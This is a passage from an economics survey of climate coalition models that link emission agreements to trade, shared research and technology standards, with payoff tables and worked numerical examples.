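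Barrett and Dannenberg also tried the higher threshold without the commitment, and it did no better than letting one player decide. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concluded that a link needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority. This suggests that changing only the number of votes required, as in Carraro and Marchiori's comparison of unanimity with majority voting, may not be enough when countries must also trust one another to cooperate afterwards.

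Under the rule with commitment, 60% of the groups with small trade gains rejected the link at first. A player could not lose by voting for it, because it would take effect only with enough committed contributors. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that some players had naive expectations. Someone who thinks the others choose at random would expect to earn more by voting against the link and keeping the tokens. Governments have more experience and expert advice than students, but they also face larger losses if they misjudge one another.

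### Compulsory links can backfire

Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, call a compulsory link like Carraro and Marchiori's a tie-in. Under voluntary linkage, by contrast, countries may trade concessions across issues but can still make separate deals. In their model, three identical countries trade with one another and share a pollution problem. Conconi and Perroni assume that agreements are binding and ask whether any country or pair of countries would break away from full cooperation on both issues.

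With one set of parameters, a tie-in preserves full cooperation. Each country gets 0.722 when all three cooperate on everything. Without a tie-in, one country could leave the environmental agreement, stay in the trade agreement and get 0.742. The other two would continue to cooperate on pollution because stopping would leave them slightly worse off. With a tie-in, a country that left the environmental agreement would also lose the trade agreement and get only 0.642, so all three stay.

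With another set of values, in which trade matters less, a tie-in ends full cooperation. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 instead of 0.907 if the other two keep cooperating on pollution. Without a tie-in, the other two would end their environmental agreement and keep their trade agreement, which would raise each one's payoff from 0.866 to 0.868 and cut the deserter's to 0.859. No country leaves, because each expects this response. With a tie-in, the remaining two would have to end their trade agreement as well, and each would get only 0.863. They therefore keep cooperating on both issues, and the deserter gains by leaving.

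Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of two parameters, the importance of trade and how damage from pollution rises with emissions. The tie-in changed the outcome in 37% of them, and in a tenth of those cases it did harm. These percentages count combinations of assumed values, so they are not the odds that a real tie-in would fail. Some results also changed when they altered how countries bargain. A tie-in was more likely to help when the environmental stakes were small compared with trade, so they doubted its value for climate change.

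They also raised a problem for any model in which countries adopt such a rule in advance. If countries could enforce a tie-in, they might also be able to enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all partial trade deals. The six-country example has the same problem. When g is 1, five countries sign the linked agreement, and each of them would gain 1 by letting the sixth share research without signing the treaty. The vote to link sustains the agreement only if the five would refuse to do this.

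## Could shared research have brought the United States back to Kyoto?

In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The country had produced about 32% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990, and it would have had to cut its emissions by 25–30% in 2010 to meet its target. Its exit also weakened the treaty for the countries that stayed, because it removed the largest buyer from their market in emission permits. Eight estimates put the resulting fall in the permit price at between 35% and 89%, which gave those countries less reason to cut emissions or develop cleaner technology.

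Buchner, Carraro and colleagues asked in *Back to Kyoto?* (2002) whether Europe, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by offering to share research with it only if it accepted its Kyoto target. The linkage models in the previous sections treat countries as identical and assume that members will shut out a country that refuses to sign. Buchner and colleagues used regions that differ in size and research spending, and they checked whether members would want to shut such a country out.

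### The offer

The model is ETC-RICE, an extended version of Nordhaus and Yang's RICE model of the world economy and the climate. It has six regions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. A planner in each region chooses how much to invest, how much to spend on research and how much to cut emissions. Research adds to the region's stock of knowledge, which raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output.

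Regions also learn from one another. Some of the world's knowledge reaches every region, including those outside a research club. Club members obtain an additional share, measured by the parameter β. When β is close to zero, a member learns little more than an outsider. A higher β makes membership more valuable and corresponds to a lower outsider spillover λ, because more of what members learn is closed to outsiders. Buchner and colleagues ran the model with β set to 0.10, 0.20, 0.33, 0.66, 1.00 and 1.50 rather than estimating it.

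In the model, Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union are committed to meeting their Kyoto targets indefinitely from 2010, so their only choice is whether to share research. China and the rest of the world stay out of both agreements. Buchner and colleagues also ruled out permit trading to give linkage its best chance of working. A country that cannot buy permits has to make all its cuts at home, so it has more use for better technology.

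The table shows each region's payoff in four situations when β is 0.66. Payoffs are total consumption from 1990 to 2050, with later years discounted.

| Situation | United States | European Union | Japan | Former Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared research, US misses its target | 22.5259 | 27.8559 | 12.1190 | 3.8860 |
| US accepts the offer: all four share research and meet their targets | 22.5429 | 27.9862 | 12.1797 | 3.8879 |
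| All four share research, US misses its target | 22.6366 | 27.9758 | 12.1761 | 3.8876 |
| The other three share research without the US | 22.3643 | 27.9313 | 12.1862 | 3.8869 |

### Would it have worked?

Buchner and colleagues first checked whether a link was needed. It was, because the United States would rather share research without cutting emissions (22.6366) than do both (22.5429).

They then tested whether all four regions would gain from the linked agreement, compared with the first row. Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union gain at every value of β. The United States gains only at higher values, because it alone has to start paying for abatement. At β = 0.33 it would get 22.4741, less than the 22.5259 it already has. At 0.66 it gains, but by less than 0.1% of its consumption. They tested no value between these two, but the American payoff rises smoothly with β, and linear interpolation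 puts the threshold just below 0.6.

The United States loses by leaving the linked agreement at every tested value of β from 0.20 upward, provided the others then shut it out of the research club. At β = 0.66, its payoff would fall from 22.5429 to 22.3643. None of the other three members gains by leaving the club at any of the six tested values. The linked agreement is therefore both profitable and stable when β is 0.66 or more.

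The offer fails on the last test, which is whether exclusion is credible. Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, had raised this problem two years earlier. Suppose the United States has refused its target. The other three can carry out the threat and share research only among themselves, which is the last row of the table, or they can give in and share with the United States anyway, which is the row above it. Exclusion is credible only if each of the three prefers to carry it out. (The same comparison applies to a government that threatens to withhold frontier AI from a country that has rejected a safety rule.)

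Over 1990–2050, at all six values of β, Europe prefers to keep sharing research with the United States rather than exclude it. At β = 0.66, Europe's payoff is 27.9758 from sharing and 27.9313 from exclusion. The former Soviet Union also prefers sharing at that value. Japan's preference is unclear because the paper gives two figures for its payoff from sharing, 12.1761 and 12.1891, and its payoff from exclusion, 12.1862, falls between them. The lower figure, which would mean Japan prefers exclusion, better fits the trend across the other values of β, but Europe's preference is enough to fail the test.

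An American government that foresaw this would refuse the target. It would then receive the research anyway and get 22.6366 instead of 22.5429.

For 1990–2010, all three prefer exclusion when β is 0.20 or 0.66 and prefer to give in at the other four values. The offer is not profitable for the United States at 0.20, so it passes every test only when β is 0.66, and only over this shorter period.

### How much weight the thresholds can bear

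It is hard to see why exclusion should be credible at 0.20 and 0.66 but not at 0.33 or 1.00. The payoffs for 1990–2050 suggest a problem with the numbers.

| β | US accepts the offer: US payoff | US excluded: US payoff | US excluded: EU payoff | US shares but does not meet target: EU payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22.4161 | 22.5172 | 27.6532 | 27.9043 |
| 0.20 | 22.4425 | 22.3200 | 27.9117 | 27.9185 |
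| 0.33 | 22.4741 | 22.4452 | 27.8183 | 27.9367 |
| 0.66 | 22.5429 | 22.3643 | 27.9313 | 27.9758 |
| 1.00 | 22.6031 | 22.4379 | 27.9804 | 28.0095 |
| 1.50 | 22.6777 | 22.5235 | 27.9072 | 28.0506 |

Payoffs rise steadily with β when the United States is in the research club, but move up and down when it is outside. Without the United States, Europe's payoff falls as β rises from 0.20 to 0.33 and again from 1.00 to 1.50, although Europe should do better as it learns more from Japan and the former Soviet Union. When β is 0.10 or 0.33, Europe gets less in this club of three than the 27.8559 it gets with no club.

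Buchner and colleagues do not explain these jumps, which may come from the computation and have no economic meaning. Tol and colleagues reported that their software had difficulty with a much simpler game of the same kind, and they had to reach the solution in stages.

The finding that the United States would stay in the linked agreement from β = 0.66 still holds despite this problem, because the highest American payoff from being excluded, at any β, is 22.5235, which is below 22.5429. The lower threshold of 0.20 is much less reliable. If the American payoff outside the agreement were about 22.52 across the whole range of β, as it is at both ends, the United States would stay only at β = 0.66 or above.

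It is also hard to tell when Europe's threat to exclude the United States is credible. At β = 0.66, Europe loses 0.0445 by carrying out the threat, which is less than any of the jumps in its payoff from one row to the next. The two values of β at which exclusion looks credible over 1990–2010 are also the two at which Europe's payoff from it jumps up. Europe did worse by excluding the United States in all six of the longer runs, which is some evidence that the threat is weak but does not establish at which values of β it would fail.

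### The country to attract was the largest source of research

The United States spent heavily on research, so its partners had more to gain from a shared pool than it did, and they would have hurt themselves by excluding it. At β = 0.66, American research is worth 0.0445 to Europe (the difference between the last two rows of the first table), while American abatement is worth 0.0104 (the difference between the two rows above those). Europe would lose about four times as much by shutting the United States out as it would gain from American compliance.

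Buchner and colleagues attributed their result partly to the small environmental benefits in ETC-RICE. But larger benefits would do little to make the threat of excluding the United States from shared research more credible. Once the United States has refused, it will miss its target whether or not the others share research with it. By excluding it, they would lose its research and gain hardly any abatement. If Europe cared more about the climate, it would have a stronger reason to make the threat, but not much more reason to carry it out. The main exception is that exclusion would slow American growth, so the United States might emit somewhat less.

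The six-country example can also show what happens when countries supply unequal amounts of research. So far, every country has supplied the same amount to each partner, for instance 1.5. Suppose instead that one country supplies 6 to each partner and the other five each supply 0.6 to each partner, which keeps the average at 1.5. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are only illustrative.

| Country that leaves the full coalition | Its gain on abatement | Research it loses if excluded | Research each remaining member loses by excluding it |
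|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Small supplier | 7.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

The threat of exclusion is strong enough to keep the small suppliers in the agreement, and carrying it out would do the members little harm. But the threat is too weak to keep the large supplier in, and excluding that country would hurt each remaining member twice as much as the country itself. Exclusion therefore works best against countries that depend on the club's research and contribute little of their own.

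In ETC-RICE the balance is less extreme. Exclusion would hurt the United States more than it would hurt Europe, and a credible threat of it would be enough to change the American decision.

### Keeping cleaner technology from a defector

Tol and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about credibility using a model in which knowledge comes from abatement itself. Firms that have to cut emissions gain experience that lowers the cost of later cuts. The cost of cutting a fraction R of emissions is proportional to R²/H, where H is the stock of knowledge. If technology spreads freely, every country's abatement adds to the same H, but if the coalition keeps its technology to itself, a country outside it has only the knowledge it gains from its own cuts.

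Losing access to the coalition's technology always hurts the defector, so Tol and colleagues called the threat real. But they expected the defector to respond by withholding its own technology, which would cost it virtually nothing. The coalition would then pay more to cut its own emissions, and the defector might emit more because its own cuts had also become more expensive. Carrying out the threat therefore hurts the coalition too, though less when the defector is relatively small, as in the six-country example.

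They also asked whether exclusion, if carried out, would deter a country from leaving. In their main simulation, a country with a tenth of the coalition's emissions considered leaving, and losing access to the coalition's technology offset only about a thousandth of what it would gain by free-riding. With the parameters most favorable to the threat, the loss still offset only about a thirtieth of the gain. Adding side benefits of abatement, such as cleaner air, raised that share to between 7% and 57%, but they considered the assumptions behind the top figure unrealistic.

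This differs sharply from ETC-RICE, where the threat of exclusion would have been enough to keep the United States in. Research raises output throughout the economy in ETC-RICE, while the knowledge in Tol and colleagues' model is useful only for cutting emissions. As they pointed out, a country that doesn't care about climate change has no interest in such knowledge, so withholding it wouldn't punish that country.

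They also listed several practical obstacles. Companies, not governments, hold most of the patents, and others routinely pirate them. The United States was reluctant to cut emissions but was a major developer of technology. Developing countries, which would gain most from emission cuts, had the least technology to offer.

### Could transfers or prior commitment repair the threat?

If the threat isn't credible, the other three might pay the United States to abate. Such payments would require prior commitment if the countries were identical, but Buchner and colleagues, citing Botteon and Carraro, noted that this condition is weaker when countries differ. A related paper, *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries* (Carraro and Botteon, 1998), modeled five world regions bargaining over carbon dioxide, with particular attention to carbon leakage.

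Finus and McGinty (2015) showed in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* that differences between countries can help a coalition stay stable. Economists had long believed that such differences make stable coalitions smaller unless transfers even out the gains. Even without transfers, a coalition of all countries can be stable if those that value the public good most can also provide it most cheaply. With well-designed transfers, many more distributions of costs and benefits allow a full coalition, including some very unequal ones that produce large gains.

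Under Finus and McGinty's condition, transfers can keep every member in a coalition only if the coalition's total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving on its own while the others stayed. If it is, the coalition can give each member its outside payoff and share anything left over.

The same reasoning applies to the American decision in *Back to Kyoto?*. When β is 0.66, the United States gains 0.0937 by not abating, since the other three would share research anyway. Its compliance is worth 0.0104 to Europe, 0.0036 to Japan and 0.0003 to the former Soviet Union, or 0.0143 in all. Even if they gave the United States their entire gain, they would cover only 15% of what it gains by not abating. The share is between 13% and 16% at every value of β. These payoffs don't jump, so this result is more robust than the thresholds.

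Transfers fail here because American compliance is worth too little to the three by 2050. Lack of commitment isn't the cause, since the three are committed to their targets in the model. The calculation leaves out any benefit to China and the rest of the world, and climate damage after 2050. It also takes the Kyoto target as given, whereas coalition members in Finus and McGinty's model choose the abatement that maximizes their joint payoff. A smaller American cut would be easier to pay for, because if the United States has already abated as much as is in its own interest, the first extra ton costs it almost nothing and still benefits the others.

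Transfers were also rare in real climate negotiations. Buchner and colleagues explained that payers have an incentive to understate their gains from an agreement, and recipients to overstate their losses.

Committing in advance would work better, at least within the model. If the three could bind themselves to exclude the United States unless it signed, it would get 22.5429 with the linked agreement and 22.3643 without it, so it would sign. All four would then be better off than with no shared research. For this reason, Tol and colleagues concluded that a technology pool would have to exclude defectors automatically.

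It is less clear how governments could make exclusion automatic. A treaty can contain such a rule, but the same governments can agree to waive it. If the United States refused and β were 0.66, the United States, Europe and the former Soviet Union would all gain from waiving the rule. Carraro wrote in 1998 that no commitment to cooperate on climate was likely to be credible, and Carraro and Siniscalco had similar doubts about trade sanctions. Tol and colleagues did allow that a coalition might exclude a defector to hold itself together, even at a loss to itself.

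Competition between firms could make exclusion credible without any commitment. In Yi's market example from the section on the first model, each firm in a club of five earns less if a sixth firm gets access to the club's assets. Combining those profits with the abatement payoffs gives each of five signatories the following:

| What the five do about the sixth country | Payoff of each of the five |
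|---|---|
| It refuses to sign, and they exclude it | 8 + 17.2 = 25.2 |
| It refuses to sign, and they share with it anyway | 8 + 13.8 = 21.8 |
| It signs, and they share with it | 12.5 + 13.8 = 26.3 |

The five would exclude a country that refused to sign, because sharing research with it would strengthen a competitor and bring no abatement. They would admit it if it signed, because each would gain 4.5 from its abatement and lose 3.4 in the market. If its entry made each of them lose more than 4.5, they would keep it out even if it signed. In this example, the link works only when admitting another country causes members some loss, but less than they gain from its abatement.

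ETC-RICE does not include such competition. Its regions affect one another through the climate and knowledge, so a more productive United States takes no business away from European firms. Adding competition would make excluding the United States more attractive to Europe, though Europe would still have to weigh that benefit against losing American research.

### Sharing research without emission targets

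The four regions wanted to share research whether or not the United States cut its emissions, so Buchner and colleagues also tried dropping the emission targets. Barrett had proposed a similar treaty in 2001, with joint funding for basic research on clean energy and common technical standards to spread the results. Carraro and Buchner (2004) explained in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol* that this approach is attractive because countries have much less incentive to free-ride on technological cooperation than on emission cuts.

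In ETC-RICE, an agreement on research alone is profitable and stable once β reaches 0.20, both for the four regions and for the whole world, but emissions go up. The table shows the changes for β = 0.66, compared with a world in which Europe, Japan and the former Soviet Union meet their Kyoto targets and nobody shares research.

| Who shares research | Global emissions, 2010 | Emissions per unit of output, 2010 | Global emissions, 2050 | Emissions per unit of output, 2050 |
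|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, EU, Japan, former Soviet Union | +13.0% | +12.7% | +48.6% | +47.8% |
| All six regions | +2.3% | +1.5% | +9.5% | +8.6% |

Buchner and colleagues explained that shared research makes economies grow, which raises emissions more than cleaner technology lowers them. Some of the knowledge also reaches China and the rest of the world and speeds up their growth. When those regions join the club, they get more of the knowledge that makes production cleaner, so global emissions rise by much less.

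But growth is probably not the main reason for the 13% and 48% increases. The comparison both adds shared research and removes the targets of three regions, and Buchner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the missing targets explain why the increase by 2050 is so large. Two other results support this. Raising β from 0.10 to 1.50 makes shared knowledge far more important, but it raises the 2010 increase only from 12.96% to 13.13% and slightly reduces the 2050 increase. More knowledge also lowers emissions per unit of output in every region of the model, so the rise in emissions per unit of output must come from weaker abatement or from a shift of production toward dirtier regions. A run with neither targets nor shared research would have separated the effects of the two changes.

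The experiment shows that shared research was no substitute for emission targets in this model, but did much better as a complement to them. When the four regions shared research and also met their targets, global emissions were lower than the Kyoto target required. Zhu (2025), in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, also found advantages in combining the two, with technology-sharing in a climate club producing larger collective benefits than sanctions did.

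## Which research to share: general productivity or cheaper abatement

Tol and colleagues found that a country has less reason to free-ride if it would lose access to desirable foreign technology by doing so. The size of this effect depends partly on what the technology is for. *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability* (Lessmann and Edenhofer, 2011) compares research that raises productivity with research that makes cutting emissions cheaper, and finds that productivity research attracts more members.

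### The growth model

Lessmann and Edenhofer (2008) set out the model in slides of the same title for a conference in Bern. The model describes identical regions whose economies grow over many decades. Each region divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, research that makes labor more productive, and abatement capital, which lowers emissions per unit of output. Emissions from all regions warm the climate, and warming destroys part of every region's output.

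A region's output before climate damage is k^β(al)^(1−β), where k is capital, l is labor and a is labor productivity. Its emissions per unit of output are (1+m)^(−ψ), where m is abatement capital. Research cooperation lets a member use what other members know. A member's effective productivity is a weighted sum of all regions' productivity, and the agreement raises the weights between members but not those for outsiders. In the alternative version, members share abatement technology instead.

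The slides measure the strength of each spillover by the percentage it adds to consumption, so the two kinds of research can be compared directly. They report that sharing research can bring about full cooperation, and that productivity research is the stronger incentive. Without shared research or tariffs, the largest stable coalition in a similar growth model with nine identical countries had only three or four members (Lessmann, Marschinski and Edenhofer, 2009, *The Effects of Tariffs on Coalition Formation*).

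### Inside and outside payoffs

Lessmann and Edenhofer explained the difference with two curves, one for each side of the internal stability condition. The inside payoff, P(c), is what a member gets by staying, and the outside payoff, Q(c−1), is what it would get by leaving.

Sharing productivity research raises only the payoff to members, while sharing abatement research also raises the payoff to outsiders. Members with cheaper abatement cut their emissions further, and outsiders benefit from those cuts.

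In the six-country example, which is an illustration and not a published result, abating a units costs a country working alone a²/2. Suppose that in a coalition of size c, shared abatement research divides this cost by 1 + γ(c−1), where γ measures how much each partner's research helps. When γ is 1/12, sharing abatement research adds 7.5 to each member's payoff in the full coalition, the same as sharing productivity research worth 1.5 per partner. Outsiders cannot use either kind of research.

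| What members share | Payoff in the full coalition | Payoff after leaving it | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Productivity research | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Abatement research | 20 | 28.3 | 8.3 |

All six countries sign when members share productivity research, but only three sign when they share abatement research, the same number as without a club. If a country leaves the full coalition in the abatement case, the other five each abate 6.7 units, instead of the 5 they would abate without shared research. The extra abatement is worth 8.3 to the country that left. That country benefits more from the research than a member does, even though it cannot use it, because it pays for none of the extra abatement.

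More powerful abatement research helps smaller coalitions grow in this example. A fourth country signs once γ reaches ¼, and a fifth once γ reaches 2, when sharing has cut the members' abatement costs by almost 90%. But the gain from leaving the full coalition is 7.5 + 10γ, so better research makes that coalition less stable. Abatement research may do less for cooperation in this example than in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, since their slides do not limit full cooperation to the productivity case.

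*Low-carbon Power Technologies and the Stability of International Climate Cooperation* (Duscha, Kersting and colleagues, 2021) reports a related result from a model of the world economy. In the model, global cooperation was stable only under average or pessimistic assumptions about how quickly solar power, wind power and carbon capture improve.

### Which threat members would carry out

The kind of research also affects whether exclusion is credible. Suppose five countries share abatement research and the sixth has refused to sign. If they let it use their research, it will abate 1.4 units instead of 1, and each of the five will gain 0.4. The sixth country therefore has no reason to believe that they will withhold the research. Lessmann and Edenhofer concluded that restricting research to members is credible only when the research concerns productivity.

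That conclusion can be reconciled with *Back to Kyoto?*, where Europe preferred to keep sharing productivity research with the United States. In that paper, excluding the United States would also have deprived Europe of valuable American research, whereas Lessmann and Edenhofer's argument concerns only what members lose by withholding their own research. Members lose nothing by withholding it if the research benefits only the partners who share it.

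### A benefit unrelated to the public good

Lessmann and Edenhofer's slides draw the general lesson that cooperation on technology unrelated to climate change gives countries a stronger incentive to join. In the earlier formula, the members' advantage depended on keeping research from leaking. The comparison adds a further condition, because even perfectly secret research loses its pull if members use it to produce more of the public good. (For AI, access to capable models would correspond roughly to productivity research, and shared safety research to abatement research.)

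Trade is another benefit that has little to do with abatement. In the nine-country model, a tariff of 1.5 to 4% on goods from non-members was enough to bring every country into the coalition. Lessmann, Marschinski and Edenhofer found that members' gains fall once tariffs pass a certain level. Very high tariffs make members worse off, so the threat to impose them becomes less credible.

Productivity research does nothing to clean up production, and in the ETC-RICE model it can add to emissions by making economies grow. It helps the climate only by giving more countries a reason to join the coalition and abate. In Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, this indirect effect is large enough that sharing productivity research does more for both the environment and global welfare than sharing abatement research. This result depends on the agreement requiring members to choose abatement jointly.

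### Adding a technology standard

Barrett's proposed treaty relied on common technical standards as well as joint research. Countries may find standards easier to accept than emission cuts. A technology often becomes cheaper and more useful as others adopt it, and a country that ignores the standard may be unable to sell its products abroad.

Lessmann and Edenhofer tested this idea by adding a standard that limits emissions per unit of output to below the level regions would choose without cooperation. They assumed that these incentives would lead every region to adopt the standard, including those outside the coalition. The standard did not attract members by itself, but it increased participation when combined with shared research.

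They again explain this by comparing members with outsiders. Without shared research, the coalition is small and its members abate only a little more than outsiders, so a standard affects both groups in much the same way. With shared research, the coalition is larger and its members already abate a good deal, so the standard mainly burdens outsiders and reduces what they gain from staying out.

The six-country example shows part of this mechanism. Suppose every country must abate at least 2 units, twice what it would choose alone. Members of a coalition of three or more already meet this standard, but a country that leaves can no longer cut its abatement to 1, so it gains 0.5 less by leaving. Without shared research, three countries sign with or without the standard, because even with it a fourth would gain 1 by leaving. If productivity research is worth 1.45 per partner, the standard raises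 the number of signatories from five to six.

The research value in that calculation is deliberately close to the point where the sixth country would sign anyway. A stricter standard of 3 units would bring in a fourth country without any research, so standards do not always fail on their own. Lessmann and Edenhofer wrote only that standards alone are unlikely to raise participation. The assumption that outsiders comply with the standard matters more. In the example, a country that could leave the coalition and ignore the standard could go back to abating 1 unit, so the standard would not affect its decision.

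Standards had another weakness in the growth model. Strict ones could cut cumulative emissions to the level best for the world, and even further, but they achieved the best level of welfare only when combined with research cooperation. Lessmann and Edenhofer suggested that governments could negotiate the standard separately, which would split the work into two steps and keep the environmental agreement simple. This fits the view of de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues (2007), who expected in *International Technology-Oriented Agreements to Address Climate Change* that agreements on shared research would make climate cooperation more efficient but have limited environmental effect on their own.

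### Twelve unequal regions

Nagashima and Dellink (2008) were much less optimistic about shared technology in *Technology spillovers and stability of international climate coalitions*. Their 2007 working paper with the same title used STACO, a model that divides the world into twelve regions with different abatement costs and different benefits from a stable climate. The United States, the European Union and Japan together receive almost two thirds of the global benefit from abatement, and Brazil receives 1.5%. Coalition members trade emission permits, so a member with cheap abatement can earn money by cutting emissions by more than its share.

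All spillovers in this model lower the cost of abatement, and the model assumes they are larger when they come from regions with low emissions per unit of output. Nagashima and Dellink checked all 4,084 possible outcomes under four assumptions about which regions learn from which. The coalition of the United States and China had the highest global payoff under all four.

| Who benefits from spillovers | Number of stable coalitions | Global payoff with a US–China coalition (billion dollars) | Carbon dioxide stock in 2110 with that coalition (billion tons of carbon) |
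|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 6,705 | 1,436.3 |
| Every region, whether or not it signs | 13 | 7,560 | 1,425.7 |
| Every region, plus extra for members | 14 | 7,584 | 1,425.4 |
| As above, plus a smaller extra for outsiders | 11 | 7,590 | 1,425.3 |

Every coalition counted in the table has two or three members. Spillovers that reach all regions raise payoffs considerably but give no region a reason to sign. The extra spillovers for members add only 0.3% to the global payoff, but they stabilize one new coalition of Japan, the European Union and the fast-growing Asian economies, because Japan no longer wants to leave it.

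In the last row, outsiders learn from the coalition at a fifth of the rate that members do (λ = 0.2). Three two-member coalitions, such as Japan and the former Soviet Union, became unstable because other regions now wanted to join and the existing members were willing to admit them. No member had left them, so the drop from 14 to 11 stable coalitions was not caused by free-riding.

Nagashima and Dellink repeated the exercise with other assumptions. In one version, a region could learn only from the most advanced member instead of from all members' combined knowledge. In others, spillovers changed the shape of the cost curve instead of lowering the whole curve. The list of stable coalitions changed slightly, but the coalitions stayed small. They concluded that spillovers between members would have to be extremely strong to overcome free-riding.

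### Why the models disagree

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nagashima and Dellink studied only research that makes abatement cheaper, which Lessmann and Edenhofer found less effective than productivity research. The STACO results are therefore not evidence against sharing productivity research. The studies disagree about how effective research into cheaper abatement can be.

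Weak spillovers explain only part of the gap between the models. With the main values in STACO, membership speeds up the fall in a region's abatement costs by less than half a percentage point a year, even if all twelve regions join. The extra spillovers add only about 2% to what the United States would lose by leaving its coalition with China. Nagashima and Dellink had no good data for choosing the spillover values, so they also tried spillovers up to ten times as strong. Some stable coalitions then had four members, but none had more, and the coalition of the United States and China still did best.

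Membership rules also differ, but the right to refuse applicants cannot be what keeps STACO's coalitions small. In the main version of STACO, members have this right, and the United States and China use it to keep Japan out. When Nagashima and Dellink opened membership to everyone, only two stable coalitions remained, each with two members.

A more likely cause is that the regions are unequal. Among identical regions, a benefit large enough to keep one member in the agreement will keep them all in. In STACO, cheaper abatement is worth little to a region that gains little from a stable climate, unless its partners pay it to abate. Permit trading provides some payments, but they depend on each region's share of emissions, not on what it would gain by leaving. Lessmann, Eyckmans and colleagues, including Nagashima and Dellink, later compared several climate models and found that transfers designed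 to counteract free-riding allow much more cooperation. Nagashima and Dellink had reported from earlier work that changing the transfer scheme altered which regions joined but not their main conclusions. The schemes they compared may not have been designed to counteract free-riding.

Where the knowledge comes from may also matter. In Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, regions build up productivity and abatement capital by investing, so a coalition can invest more because all its members will benefit. In STACO, a region's technology follows a fixed path whatever the coalition does. STACO therefore leaves out this extra investment, which is one of the main advantages of cooperating on research, and probably underestimates the effect of spillovers.

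But letting countries invest in research does not guarantee a large coalition. In *Environmental Agreements, Research and Technological Spillovers*, Eichner and Kollenbach modeled countries that choose their emissions, research spending and renewable energy capacity. In theory, both joint research and technology transfers between members could enlarge the stable coalition, but when they fitted the model to data, the stable coalition under a complete contract was still quite small.

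## What happens when research reaches outsiders or must be funded jointly

Carraro and Siniscalco assumed that outsiders learn nothing from the research club and that each firm decides for itself how much research to do. El-Sayed and Rubio instead assumed that some of the club's research leaks out and that members decide together how much each will spend. Their agreement covers only research, so each country still chooses its own emissions.

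### Sharing results and sharing costs

Let x be the amount of research a country does and y the amount it can use. An outsider can use all of its own research and a fraction λ of everyone else's:

y = x + λ × (research by all other countries)

Members share everything with one another, so each member can use

y = (research by all members) + λ × (research by all outsiders).

The game has three stages. Countries first decide whether to sign the agreement. They then choose how much research to do, members jointly and outsiders alone. Finally, each country sets its own emissions, which are lower the more research it can use.

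El-Sayed and Rubio proved that at most six countries sign, however many there are, and that the number falls to three as λ rises. Their formulas give the following ranges.

| Signatories | λ with ten countries | λ with a hundred countries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | up to 0.054 | up to 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.054 to 0.247 | 0.006 to 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.247 to 0.483 | 0.032 to 0.085 |
| 3 | above 0.483 | above 0.085 |

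With a hundred countries, a leak of 9% is enough to bring the coalition back to three, because small leaks to many outsiders add up. (For frontier AI, λ would depend on how quickly outsiders can copy or match the leading models.)

Even when none of its research reaches outsiders, a coalition stops growing at six members. Outsiders still benefit from the lower emissions. Suppose a country acting alone would do 1 unit of research. In a coalition of c countries, each unit lowers emissions in all c countries, and each member counts the benefit to all of them, so each member does c² units.

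El-Sayed and Rubio then considered an agreement in which members share results but each decides its own spending. A member's research still lowers emissions in all c countries, but each member now counts only its own benefit, so it does c units of research. The table compares the two agreements when ten countries have signed and nothing leaks. It uses El-Sayed and Rubio's formulas, with units chosen to keep the numbers simple.

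| | Members set research jointly | Each member sets its own |
|---|---|---|
| Research by each member | 100 | 10 |
| Benefit to each member | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost to each member | 5,000 | 50 |
| Member's payoff | 5,000 | 950 |
| Payoff after leaving | 6,561.5 | 729.5 |
| Gain from leaving | 1,561.5 | −220.5 |

Joint decisions make the benefit ten times as large but the cost a hundred times as large, because cost rises with the square of the amount of research. A country that leaves saves nearly all of its 5,000 in costs and still gets about two thirds of the benefit. When each member chooses its own amount of research, leaving saves little, so the loss of benefits is enough to keep everyone in.

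If members only share results, every country joins at any λ below 1, whatever the number of countries. But El-Sayed and Rubio found that this agreement achieves less than 19% of the possible gain with ten countries and less than 2% with a hundred.

### Breakthrough technologies

Barrett asked in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) whether a treaty could do better by aiming for a technology that eliminates emissions. In his model, one treaty funds the research and another commits its members to adopt the technology. Any country may use the research results, but adopting the technology costs a country more than it gains from eliminating its own emissions.

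Suppose there are 20 countries, and each one that adopts the technology gives every country a benefit of 1. This example ignores the cost of research.

| Cost of adoption | Signatories | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | Each country's payoff if all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 18.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 19 | 1.5 |

When adoption costs 4.5, five countries are just enough to make it worthwhile. If one left, the other four would not adopt, so nobody leaves. A sixth country would get 1.5 by signing and 5 by staying out. A coalition of 19 forms only when adoption is so expensive that each country would gain very little even from full cooperation. Barrett found an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more worthwhile to adopt as more countries use them.

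Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* by assuming that research lowers the cost of adoption. In their example with 20 countries, adoption costs 225 divided by total spending on research. If the countries together spend 225, the cost falls to 1 and each is willing to adopt without a treaty. They can share this expense equally, and none would pay less than its share, because that would raise the cost above 1 and nobody would adopt. Each country's net benefit is 7.75.

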